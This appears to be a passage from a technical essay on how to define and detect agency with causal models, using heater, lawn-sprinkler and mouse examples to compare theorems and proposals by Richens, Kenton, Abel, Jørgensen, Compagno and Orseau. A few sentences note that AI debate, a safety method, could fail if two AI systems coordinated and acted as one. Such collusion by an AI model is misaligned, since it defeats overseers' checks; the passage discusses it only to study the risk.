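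In the proof, the agent again has to choose between two goals, and its first move commits it to one of them. Both goals require running the heater at 17 degrees ten times, but one requires the room to warm at most *r* times and the other requires more than *r*. When *r* is 8, a good agent chooses "more than 8", which has a probability of 0.74. When *r* is 9, it chooses "at most 9", because "more than 9" has a probability of only 0.35. The switch shows that the median number of successes is 9. With the reversed heater, the median would be 1. The experimenter learns this from the first move alone, before the agent has run the heater.

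The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at reaching goals in the next step but not competent at longer ones, nobody can estimate these probabilities from its policy, even roughly. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents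 became able to handle longer goals. The requirement that an agent do well on every goal therefore seems stronger than necessary. Nayebi has since proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to choose at random.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. Their choice on an even bet shows which outcome is more likely, but not by how much. To find the probability, the experimenter can let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

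None of these results shows that the agent *uses* a model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes one. A designer could in principle work out the best move for every goal and history and store the answers in an enormous table. A device that looked up its moves in the table would satisfy the theorem, even though the designer had worked them all out beforehand.

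But these theorems establish more than the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970). Richens and Everitt point out that the earlier theorem shows only that some best possible controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be constant, in which case even the rock in the pipe would count as a model of the water. People often misread the theorem as showing that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

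The 2025 theorem also assumes that the effects of actions never change, so its agent never encounters a reversed heater. An agent could know exactly what an ordinary heater does, achieve any goal with it, and still leave it on after someone reversed it. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed world requires more causal knowledge than being good at many goals. For example, suppose a room's temperature and humidity change together within a single step, because one affects the other. To pursue any goal, the agent needs to know only how likely each combination is after each action. If someone installs a dehumidifier, the agent also needs to know whether humidity affects temperature or temperature affects humidity.

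| Result | What the agent handles | How it learns of a change | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Many environments, one utility | Someone tells it | The causal graph and probabilities behind the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | Many goals, one unchanging environment | Nothing changes | The probable results of each action |
| Nayebi, on memory | Situations that look alike but call for opposite bets | From its own history | That its memory distinguishes them |

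The memory result is the closest to the reversed heater, because the agent has to work out its situation from its own experience. This result also has the weakest conclusion, since it leaves open what else the memory contains.

### Adapting without changing the program

The controller at the start of this section adapts to the reversed heater by changing the numbers in its memory, while its program stays the same. A policy that has stopped changing can therefore still adapt if it receives evidence about what its actions do. This fits the view of Kenton and colleagues, who say only that a fixed policy "in general" is not an agent.

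Whether a trained policy has this ability depends on its training. Suppose engineers train a controller in simulated rooms with the unreliable heaters described above, and the heaters are reversed in 10% of the rooms. The engineers then stop changing the controller's program, but it still receives its earlier settings and the temperatures that followed as inputs. Suppose it has learned to choose whichever setting will make the next temperature higher on average.

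In a new room, there is a 90% chance that the heater is ordinary, so the controller switches it on. If the temperature falls, the chance drops to 50%, because an ordinary heater that fails (0.9 × 0.1) is now as likely as a reversed heater that works as usual (0.1 × 0.9). Either "on" or "off" would then cool the room by 1 degree on average. If the controller chooses "on" again and the temperature falls again, the chance that the heater is ordinary drops to 10%. Leaving it on would now cool the room by 2.28 degrees on average, so the controller switches it off.

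If only 1% of the training rooms had reversed heaters, the controller would not switch off until the temperature had fallen three times in a row. If none did, it might never switch off, however cold the room became. In that case, only the training process would adapt to a reversed heater.

Language models also combine a fixed program with changing input. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay the same while someone uses it, but the text it works from grows with each action and result. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* therefore describes language models as adapting "contextually", by responding to the history of the conversation. It contrasts them with thermostats, which don't adapt at all, and with advanced robotic grippers, which adjust their own policy if, for example, they become less responsive. This classification describes how the models work and doesn't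 measure how quickly they respond when an action starts to have a different effect.

Richens and Everitt discuss related evidence from a 2022 experiment, in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. The same weights could therefore support different behaviour on different boards. But the researchers changed only the positions of the pieces, not the rules, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could learn that a move now had a different effect.

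A direct test would give a model two commands, swap what they do halfway through a session, and count how many attempts the model takes to switch commands. In a second version, both commands would stop having any effect halfway through. A model that switched in the first version but had no consistent preference in the second would be responding to what its commands do. The experimenter would need to keep the weights fixed and make the change without telling the model, so that neither retraining nor a hint could explain the result.

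Even a policy that passes such a test may fail to adapt to other changes. Suppose the trained controller gets a heater that warms the room by 1 degree in one cycle and cools it by 3 in the next. Switching it on only in the warming cycles would keep the temperature steady. But this controller learned about only two kinds of heater, and each rise in temperature reverses the update it made after the last fall. It keeps the heater on, and the room loses 2 degrees every two cycles. Engineers who noticed could train a better controller. The controller is therefore an agent by itself for the reversed heater, but for the alternating heater the agent is the controller together with the engineers who retrain it.

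## How the answer depends on the variables and the level of detail

Whether the trained controller was an agent by itself depended on how its heater changed. The answer can also change if the modeller leaves out a variable, even when the system stays the same. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (*B*), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (*T*), and the readings are either correct or not (*C*). The graph is *B* → *T* → *C*.

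A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and its correctness finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. The labelling procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a change of scale would lead to a different thermometer. One who leaves out correctness instead finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

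| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The first two models are compatible, even though the rule for the thermometer responds to the scale only in the second, because *T̃* stands for different things in each. In the first model, it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which stays the same when the scale changes. In the second, it is which thermometer comes out of the workshop. More generally, if a model leaves out a decision, the procedure gives the decision's label to the variables it directly affects, and if a model leaves out a utility, the procedure gives the utility's label to its direct causes.

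All three modellers find an agent, and they differ only about which variables to call its decision and its goal. The second model implies only that somebody chose the thermometer to get correct readings, not that the thermometer chose anything. Other omissions can remove the agent altogether. If the model contains only the blueprint, the blueprint's rule has nothing to respond to. Adding a variable can have the same effect. The slot-machine player who repeats an arm that paid has a fixed rule once the model includes the previous pull.

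### Four properties and four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to reach them. They argue that establishing each of these properties requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

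The modeller chooses where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program built on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and even the best policy can depend on which one the modeller picks. This is the least worrying of the four choices, because two modellers who draw different boundaries are asking about different things. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ from the other choices for this reason.

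A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. One argument, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is that whether something counts as the source of its action depends entirely on the choice of causal variables. "Entirely" is too strong, because Mr Jones and the timer have the same variables and the test still distinguishes them, since only Mr Jones responds to a change in the grass. The claim also requires a case where one reasonable set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. The slot-machine player is such a case, but the thermometer isn't.

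One can say that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. To separate meaningful goals from these, an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's question of whether the goal helps explain the behaviour. This problem is worst for someone who only watches. The causal test excludes the broken thermostat and the rock because neither adapts.

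**Adaptation.** A policy that gives different actions in different situations seems adaptive, but it also seems fixed, because it always gives the same action in the same situation. This is the most serious of the four for the causal definition, because it is another form of the problem of deciding what counts as a variable and what counts as a rule.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not formally define a reference frame or prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

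### Does this make agency subjective?

A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but everyone who measures relative to the track gets the same number. Similarly, the answer for the thermometer depends on the choice of variables, but two modellers who agree on the variables and on which changes to make should agree about whether the blueprint would change.

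Someone who knows the train's speed can convert either of the passenger's speeds into the other, but the thermometer models convert in only one direction. Someone with the full model can work out the two smaller ones by leaving out a variable, but nobody can recover the blueprint from a model that omits it. This is a reason to trust the more detailed model when two models seem to disagree.

The choice of variables also has limits. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and set, and whose possible values cover every case without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Jørgensen and colleagues describe one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility were a separate variable, the two would be logically linked, and nobody could change one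 without changing the other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a way of scoring the variables, such as the number of bicycles, rather than as a variable in the graph.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. For example, a mouse going for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it later.

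Experiments can answer some of these questions. If an experimenter relieves the mouse's hunger in some other way and it stops looking for cheese, the cheese was only a means of relieving hunger. The first model made cheese the utility because it left out hunger, just as the third modeller made the thermometer the utility. Whether a well-fed mouse still runs for cheese doesn't depend on the model. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment shows when to stop adding variables, so a description of the mouse's goal always depends on which variables the model includes.

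Other theories leave more to the observer. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, the way the agent and its environment change is physical and testable, but the observer decides which states count as good. The agent's "norms" and "beliefs" therefore depend on the observer as much as on the agent, and a different observer might attribute different ones to it. The causal test is at least meant to discover the goal by experiment. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, defends a position between the two extremes, in which agents are real relative to a perspective, but not an external one. That could work for people and perhaps mice, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a thermostat.

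### Two agents with one goal

The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on the model. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility, but only the human knows the human's preferences, so the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. In the version that Kenton and colleagues discuss, each makes two decisions, and all four affect the shared utility. Terminal edges therefore connect all four decision rules to the utility's rule, and the procedure finds one agent where there should be two.

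This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose first assumption is that no two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows between the decision rules are correct and only the last step, the assignment to agents, is wrong. They suggest looking for loops among the rules.

Suppose Mr Jones wants his grass long on half of all days and short on the others. Each evening, he ties a red or a blue ribbon to the gate for a robot mower, which sees only the ribbon. He and the mower each score 1 if the grass ends up as he wanted. The best rule for choosing ribbons depends on the mower's rule for reading them, and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between the two rules. If Mr Jones did the mowing himself and remembered what he wanted, he could ignore the ribbon. His rule for mowing would then not depend on his rule for choosing ribbons, so there would be no loop.

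The suggestion is therefore to treat a loop among one supposed agent's decision rules as a sign of two agents. But if Mr Jones forgot overnight what he wanted, and tied the ribbon to remind himself, the loop would come back. The procedure would then divide him into an evening agent and a morning agent, because the graph is the same as it is for a man with a mower.

### The actor and the critic

In the opposite case, the detailed model has two agents and a simpler model has one. An example is an actor-critic system, a learning program with two parts. The critic is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action would bring, and the actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward.

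Suppose that such a program runs Mr Jones's sprinkler and gets a reward of 1 if the grass is green. As before, the soil is certain to be wet if the sprinkler is on, and wet with probability 0.3 if it is off. If *s* is the chance of wet soil after an action, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the chances of green grass in dry and wet soil, the critic's best prediction for that action is

*r*₀(1 − *s*) + *r*₁*s*.

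| Situation | Prediction for watering | Prediction for not watering | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grass | 1 | 0.3 | Waters |
| Grass that yellows when wet | 0 | 0.7 | Doesn't water |
| Grass that yellows when wet, critic's rule held fixed | 1 | 0.3 | Waters |

The last row shows that the actor doesn't respond to the grass directly, so no arrow runs from the rule for the grass to the actor's rule. The critic responds to the grass, and the actor responds to the critic. Kenton and colleagues' procedure correctly identifies both as agents, since the actor chooses actions to get high predictions and the critic chooses predictions to match the reward.

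The program as a whole is obviously trying to make the grass green, but an analysis of the actor or the critic alone would suggest that nothing is. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which doesn't depend on the lawn once the critic has made it. The critic is trying to be accurate, and it can't water anything. Kenton and colleagues point out that a graph with only the action, the state of the world and the reward is also accurate, though less detailed. That graph has a single agent, which pursues the reward.

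Leaving out the critic has the same effect as leaving out the blueprint. With no critic to hold fixed, the experimenter sees the action change whenever the grass changes, and draws a direct arrow between them. Kenton and colleagues didn't prove that this simpler graph is a legitimate description of the same program, but Jørgensen and colleagues give an argument that it is.

### When a simpler model is faithful

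Jørgensen and colleagues ask when several agents count as one. They worry that a group of simple AI systems might come to act as a single agent, with goals that none of the systems has individually. They define an agent relative to a utility and a rationality relation, which lists the acceptable decision rules for each setting of all the other rules. A mechanism is an agent if it always follows a rule on the list. They mainly use best response, a relation that lists the rules with the highest expected utility.

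If the utility is constant, every rule is optimal and everything counts as an agent. A non-trivial agent must therefore behave differently in at least two situations. This excludes the rock but not the lump of salt, which dissolves when someone widens the pipe, because a constant utility allows any behaviour. To exclude the salt, the definition would also have to require a utility that rules out some behaviour.

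Their second idea is mechanised abstraction, which specifies when a simple model with rules faithfully represents a more detailed one. The modeller has to provide three things:

- **An alignment.** Each variable in the simple model corresponds to one or more variables in the detailed model. The modeller can leave some detailed variables out, but can't use any of them twice.
- **A translation of values**, which could turn a thousand votes into one national policy.
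- **A translation of changes to rules.** Some changes in the detailed model may have no translation.

To predict the effect of a change, one can either make the change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the simple model. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if both methods give the same probabilities for every change that has a translation, and when nothing is changed. It is a *strong* abstraction if every change to a rule in the simple model is also the translation of some change in the detailed one.

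The modeller simplifies the actor-critic system by keeping the action, the state and the reward unchanged and dropping everything else. Both the detailed model and the simple model produce the action with the higher expected reward, whatever the chances of wet soil and green grass. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that, in this model, the program is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

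The proof covers changes to the lawn but not to the critic, because the critic has no counterpart in the one-agent model. If someone tampered with the critic so that it predicted 0.3 for watering and 1 for not watering, the program would let ordinary grass go brown. The one-agent model can't represent this change, so an engineer worried about tampering needs the two-agent model.

The same test gives a different answer for two agents with a shared goal. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can do better by changing alone, so both choosing 0 is a solution under best response, as is both choosing 1. A single agent who controlled both choices would choose 1 for both. The detailed model has two solutions and the merged model has one, so the merged model isn't an abstraction of the detailed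 one. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge the players anyway, because its only criterion for merging is a shared utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the merger is legitimate if each player reasons like a first mover, assuming the other will adapt. Both then choose 1, because that outcome is clearly best. If both matching outcomes had a payoff of 2, the players might choose differently, each expecting the other to follow, so they would also need an agreed way to break ties. Mr Jones and his mower face this problem, since using red to mean "mow" works exactly as well as using blue.

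### Ruling out an agent at the higher level

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a variable in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the simple model is a strong abstraction, it preserves every distinction among the values of the variable's direct causes, and the rules of the variable's corresponding parts in the detailed model never respond to any other rule. For example, a hundred timers that ignore everything can't together form something that adapts. The researchers hope such results could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the two systems began to act as one.

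A thermostat shows why the simple model has to preserve the distinctions. Suppose it turns the heater on below 20 degrees, but the modeller records only whether the room is "cool", meaning below 22. With the window shut, a cool room is at 17 degrees a quarter of the time and at 21 degrees otherwise, so the heater is on in 25% of cool periods. With the window open, the proportions are reversed and the heater is on in 75% of them. The thermostat follows the same rule in both cases, but in the simple model it seems to respond to the window.

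Leaving out a variable can have the same effect, and the conditions as Jørgensen and colleagues state them don't exclude this. Suppose the actor in the sprinkler program has a permanent rule, "read the critic's predictions and take the action with the higher one". The actor's rule never responds to anything, because the actor now observes the predictions. The simple model without the critic is still a strong abstraction, because the action has no direct causes in that model and so there are no distinctions to lose. Yet the program is a non-trivial agent in that model. The result therefore needs the further condition that the simple model includes everything the parts read. For AI debate, this would mean including any channel through which the two systems could coordinate.

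### Five countries vote on pollution

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate one. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Interventions such as taxes or campaigns lower *a* for some citizens, which makes them want less pollution. The researchers then asked whether they could predict each country's pollution by treating it as one agent with a utility of the same form.

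They compared three ways of voting:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their whole utility function, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. A system of payments makes it in everyone's interest to report honestly.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator.** The country picks a citizen at random, who decides alone.

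For example, suppose a country has three citizens who want pollution levels of 2, 4 and 9, care equally strongly, and ignore other countries. VCG sets the level at the average, 5, and median voting sets it at 4. A random dictator chooses 2, 4 or 9. If a campaign persuades the third citizen to want 6, the VCG level falls to 4 and the median stays at 4.

To fit the model, the researchers first changed the preferences of citizens in other countries and measured how each country responded to the total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to estimate how the citizens' preferences determine the country's. They tested the model on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the outcome that occurs without an intervention. The errors in the table are averaged over the tests and summed over the five countries.

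| Voting mechanism | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is a check on the method, since it was almost guaranteed. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so under VCG a country is exactly an agent whose utility is that sum. The remaining error comes from estimation. The median voting result is more interesting because nothing guarantees that a country using median voting will behave as if it had a stable utility of this form.

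The baseline is weak because it ignores the interventions. Almost any model that learned from them would probably beat it. The simulation doesn't include a neural network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the idea of a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

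Whether a country with a random dictator is an agent also depends on the variables, so the random dictator result doesn't show that such countries aren't agents. The country does exactly what its dictator wants. If the model included the dictator's identity, the country would be an agent with the dictator's utility. Without this variable, no fixed utility can predict what the country does, because the dictator is drawn at random. In the country with three citizens, even the best single guess, 4, is wrong by 2.3 on average.

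### Does an agent need causes of its own at a higher level?

On this account, a collective agent is a good summary of what its parts do, and has no influence beyond theirs. Some researchers think that real agency requires more. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* objects that an outside observer's interpretation of a system can vary with the level the observer assumes. A related paper, *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (2026), describes a model in which the agent has a higher level with its own laws, and the characteristics of agency don't depend on external observers.

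The argument starts from the worry that a variable computed from others is redundant. Suppose a heater responds to the average of two sensor readings, *X* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. We can replace *X* with this formula throughout the equations, which then contain only the two readings. The paper concludes that such a higher-level quantity has no causal power, because it can't change unless something at the lower level changes too.

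To escape this, the model adds a list of symbols that determines which equation the system tries to satisfy. The lower level adjusts itself to reduce the error in that equation. The list changes according to a separate law,

(*c*, *w*) at the next step = *P*(*c*, *w*),

where *c* is the list and *w* stands for other variables outside the lower level. A change in *c* comes before the change it produces below, so it can be a cause. The law *P* plays the role of the "I" that starts an action.

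A heating controller with a calendar can satisfy these equations. On weekdays, it heats or cools the hall until the hall's average temperature matches the kitchen's, and at weekends it matches the hall to the bedroom. The controller keeps a list of the two rooms to compare, and the calendar changes this list without using any temperature readings. If someone reverses the heating and cooling, the controller will push the hall's temperature further and further from its target. It therefore has a higher-level law of the required kind but doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects.

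Mr Jones has the opposite problem. According to the paper, the "I" changes its beliefs and desires in response to experience. But in the equation, the next values of *c* and *w* depend only on their present values, so nothing that happens at the lower level can affect them. If Mr Jones's goals followed this law, nothing that happened to the lawn could make him give up on it. Letting *P* depend on the lower level too would repair the equation, but then the higher level would no longer be independent, which was the point of adding it.

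It's also unclear what makes the list "higher". The paper says that the system breaks no physical laws, so something physical has to store the list. If the description includes this store, the whole system follows a single combined law, of which *P* is one part. The list is then a variable at the same level as the others, like the setting of a switch.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, make a weaker proposal that doesn't need independent laws. They require the system itself to compress its detailed state into a few summary variables, which then constrain the details. This requirement separates the system's own summaries from an observer's. They classify a rolling stone and the Watt governor as non-agents because neither compresses information in this way. Deep-learning systems do, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because designers chose what the systems optimise. They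 rank agency from minimal in a bacterium to greatest in a human.

One of Horibe and Suzuki's examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, since warmth usually means that oxygen is about to run out. When experimenters reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This is good evidence of adaptation, but the change took generations, so by the causal test the agent is the bacterium together with its evolution. The example therefore separates the bacterium from a learning program less clearly than Horibe and Suzuki want, because a program also responds differently after retraining in a changed world.

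The controller that tries its heater on and off and keeps whichever setting works is a counterexample to the stronger claim that agency *requires* causes at a higher level. Its two recorded temperature changes and its switch are ordinary variables at the same level, and it responds correctly when someone reverses the heater. A defender of the claim could reply that the controller does too little to count as an agent, since it can't choose its own target. This reply would make the proposal a theory of how agents set their own goals, which is a narrower subject than how they pursue them.

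## Looking for an agent without changing mechanisms

An experimenter can show that the trial-and-error controller adapts by reversing the controller's heater. Such a test is often impossible, for example when only a record of the system's behaviour remains. Three proposals try to find agents, or their goals, without changing any rules. One looks for a statistical dependence that the causal graph doesn't predict, and the other two measure how well a goal predicts behaviour.

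### What would have happened without the agent

Compagno and Zennaro apply the first approach to their four observations of a warm room. The weather is bad in three of them, and the heater is on only in those three. Their causal graph, *W* → *T* ← *H*, doesn't predict this match between the weather and the heater.

Their explanation is an *intentional intervention*. An ordinary intervention sets the heater to some fixed value. An intentional intervention, written do⋆(*H*⋆ = *f*(*T*)), sets it to a value that depends on how warm the room would have been if nobody had acted. The model takes two steps to build:

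1. Copy every variable. The originals describe the house without the person, and the copies, marked with a star, describe the house that the researcher observes. Both versions have the same outside influences, so they have the same weather.
2. In the starred version, replace the heater's equation with *f*(*T*), where *T* is the temperature in the version without the person.

```
Without the person:   W -----> T <----- H
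                               |
                               └────────┐

↓
With the person:      W⋆ ----> T⋆ <---- H⋆
```

This twin model has no cycle, because *H*⋆ responds to *T* but affects only *T*⋆. The intervention happens in the observed world and is absent from the imagined one, which is the reverse of what researchers normally assume.

Suppose the heater stays off unless someone turns it on, and the person turns it on if the room would otherwise be cold. The model then reproduces the data:

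| Weather | Room without the person | Heater as observed | Room as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Cold | On | Warm |
| Good | Warm | Off | Warm |

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph of the system and acts much faster than the outside influences change. If it acted more slowly, the weather might improve before the person reached the switch, and the two versions of the house would no longer match.

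The result also depends on what the heater does by default. In their own simulation, the heater without the person is on at random half the time, so on some bad-weather days the room would have been warm anyway. The simulated person then sees no need for heating, sets the heater to "off", and ends up in a cold room. With good and bad weather equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time. The room is no longer always warm, but the simulated agent is still detectable because the heater depends on the weather.

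A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as the temperature here. If an agent reads a collider and sets one of its causes, that cause can come to depend on the others, although they are independent in the original graph. In the twin model, the weather affects what the temperature would be without the person, which in turn affects the person's choice. Compagno and Zennaro prove that this connection exists for any simple collider, and they treat the resulting dependence as the sign of an agent.

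Four observations are too few to establish a dependence. If the heater ignored the weather and happened to be off on one of the four days, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was off on the day with good weather. Compagno and Zennaro therefore drew 10,000 observations in their simulation.

Even with more data, a researcher could not distinguish an agent from an ordinary mechanism by the data alone. If an outdoor sensor controlled the heater, the graph would have an ordinary arrow from *W* to *H* with the equation *H* = 1 − *W*, and the data would be the same. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that a researcher who finds the unexpected dependence can either add the arrow or, if confident that the original graph is right, conclude that somebody intervened. The evidence for an agent is therefore only as good as the evidence for the graph. A timer that runs the heater in winter would also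 produce a dependence, because the season affects both the timer and the weather. Compagno and Zennaro exclude this case by assuming that the outside influences on different variables are independent.

Setting a single value could rule out the sensor. If someone brings in a portable fire on a cold day, the outdoor sensor still turns the heater on, while a person who only wants a warm room leaves it off, as would a thermostat. The twin model fits a thermostat as well as it fits a person, although a thermostat fails the intervention test.

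Some agents also go undetected. An agent that acts at random creates no dependence, though it may change how often the heater is on. An agent that does exactly what the system would have done by itself leaves no trace. Compagno and Zennaro compare such an agent to a person who lowers an arm at the speed an anaesthetised arm would fall.

### Telling intended effects from side effects

A researcher who already knows that someone is acting may want to know why. People don't intend everything their actions cause. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) treats this as crucial to the difference between explaining an action by its causes and explaining it by its purpose. In Compagno and Zennaro's example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. The two effects occur together, so watching a smoker doesn't reveal which one the smoker intends.

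Their solution does require interventions, but on the effects of smoking and not on any rule. The experimenter fixes one effect, lets the agent act, and checks whether the smoking changes. In their simulation, pleasure is 1 plus random variation, with an extra 0.5 from smoking, and the agent smokes if pleasure would have been above 1 without the intervention. By default, smoking is a coin toss. The equations give these rates:

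| What the experimenter does | How often the agent smokes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 60% |
| Fixes lung damage at 0 | About 60% |
| Fixes pleasure at 0 | Never |

The agent ignores the damage and responds to the pleasure, so Compagno and Zennaro conclude that it smokes for pleasure.

One more experiment on the same equations makes this conclusion doubtful. Suppose the experimenter fixes pleasure at 2, whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking now adds no pleasure, but the agent still smokes every time because 2 is above 1. The first experiments therefore showed which effect the agent responds to, but not that it smokes in order to produce that effect. The thermostat with a disconnected heater likewise keeps responding to a temperature it can't change. Kenton and colleagues' second condition for a terminal edge would exclude both cases.

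### Agent or device?

The other two proposals come from Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. We take the *physical stance* towards something when we predict what it will do from physical laws and what it is made of, and the *intentional stance* when we predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

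Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They call something a device if the best description of it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. They illustrate the difference with three of Dennett's examples:

- **A falling stone.** Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws do.
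- **A thermostat.** "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so it could go either way.
- **AlphaGo's policy network**, the part of a Go-playing program that proposes moves. It only reacts to the board, but describing how it reacts takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues consider a network that has stopped learning, as in the last example, a particularly clear case of an agent, although it would generally not count as one under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition.

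Their calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let *A* be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and let *D* be the same average over all the device rules. If the observer starts out undecided, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule gives an action for each combination of the cell in front and the last action, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The table shows how surprising the path is under each kind of description, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower numbers are better.

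| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

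For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the observer allowed for changes of goal. If the observer assumes a single goal, the agent's figure rises to 92.1 and the device description becomes more likely.

The answer therefore depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how much weight each one gets. Orseau and colleagues discuss what happens if the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. One of those programs can contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of the planner. They suggest also penalising programs that take long to run. But planning is slow, and agent descriptions aren't penalised for it,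 so everything may then look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals.

### What a record of behaviour leaves out

Kenton and colleagues make two objections. First, when a system has only a few possible actions, its behaviour is already so simple that describing it in terms of a goal can't make the description shorter.

Suppose a mouse always runs right and the cheese is always on the right. The mouse could be a device with any fixed chance of going right, or an agent that tries to get the cheese or avoid it, with any error rate. Both kinds of description give *n* runs to the right a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). If the probability that the mouse is an agent starts at 50%, it is therefore still 50% after a thousand runs.

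Now suppose the cheese is sometimes on the left, the mouse can see which side it is on, and the mouse goes to it in all twenty trials, ten on each side. A device needs a separate rule for each side, so the probability of this record is (1/11)², or 1/121. An agent needs only one goal for both sides, which gives a probability of 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore rises to 121/(121 + 21), or about 85%. A clockwork mouse that ran right every time would almost certainly be classified as a device.

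The second objection, that the method can mistake accidental success for agency, applies even when the cheese moves. A toy that steers towards anything yellow would also score 85% in those twenty trials. The record contains no trials in which someone hid the cheese under a grey cloth and put a yellow sponge on the other side. In such trials, a mouse could learn to go to the cloth, while the toy would go to the sponge.

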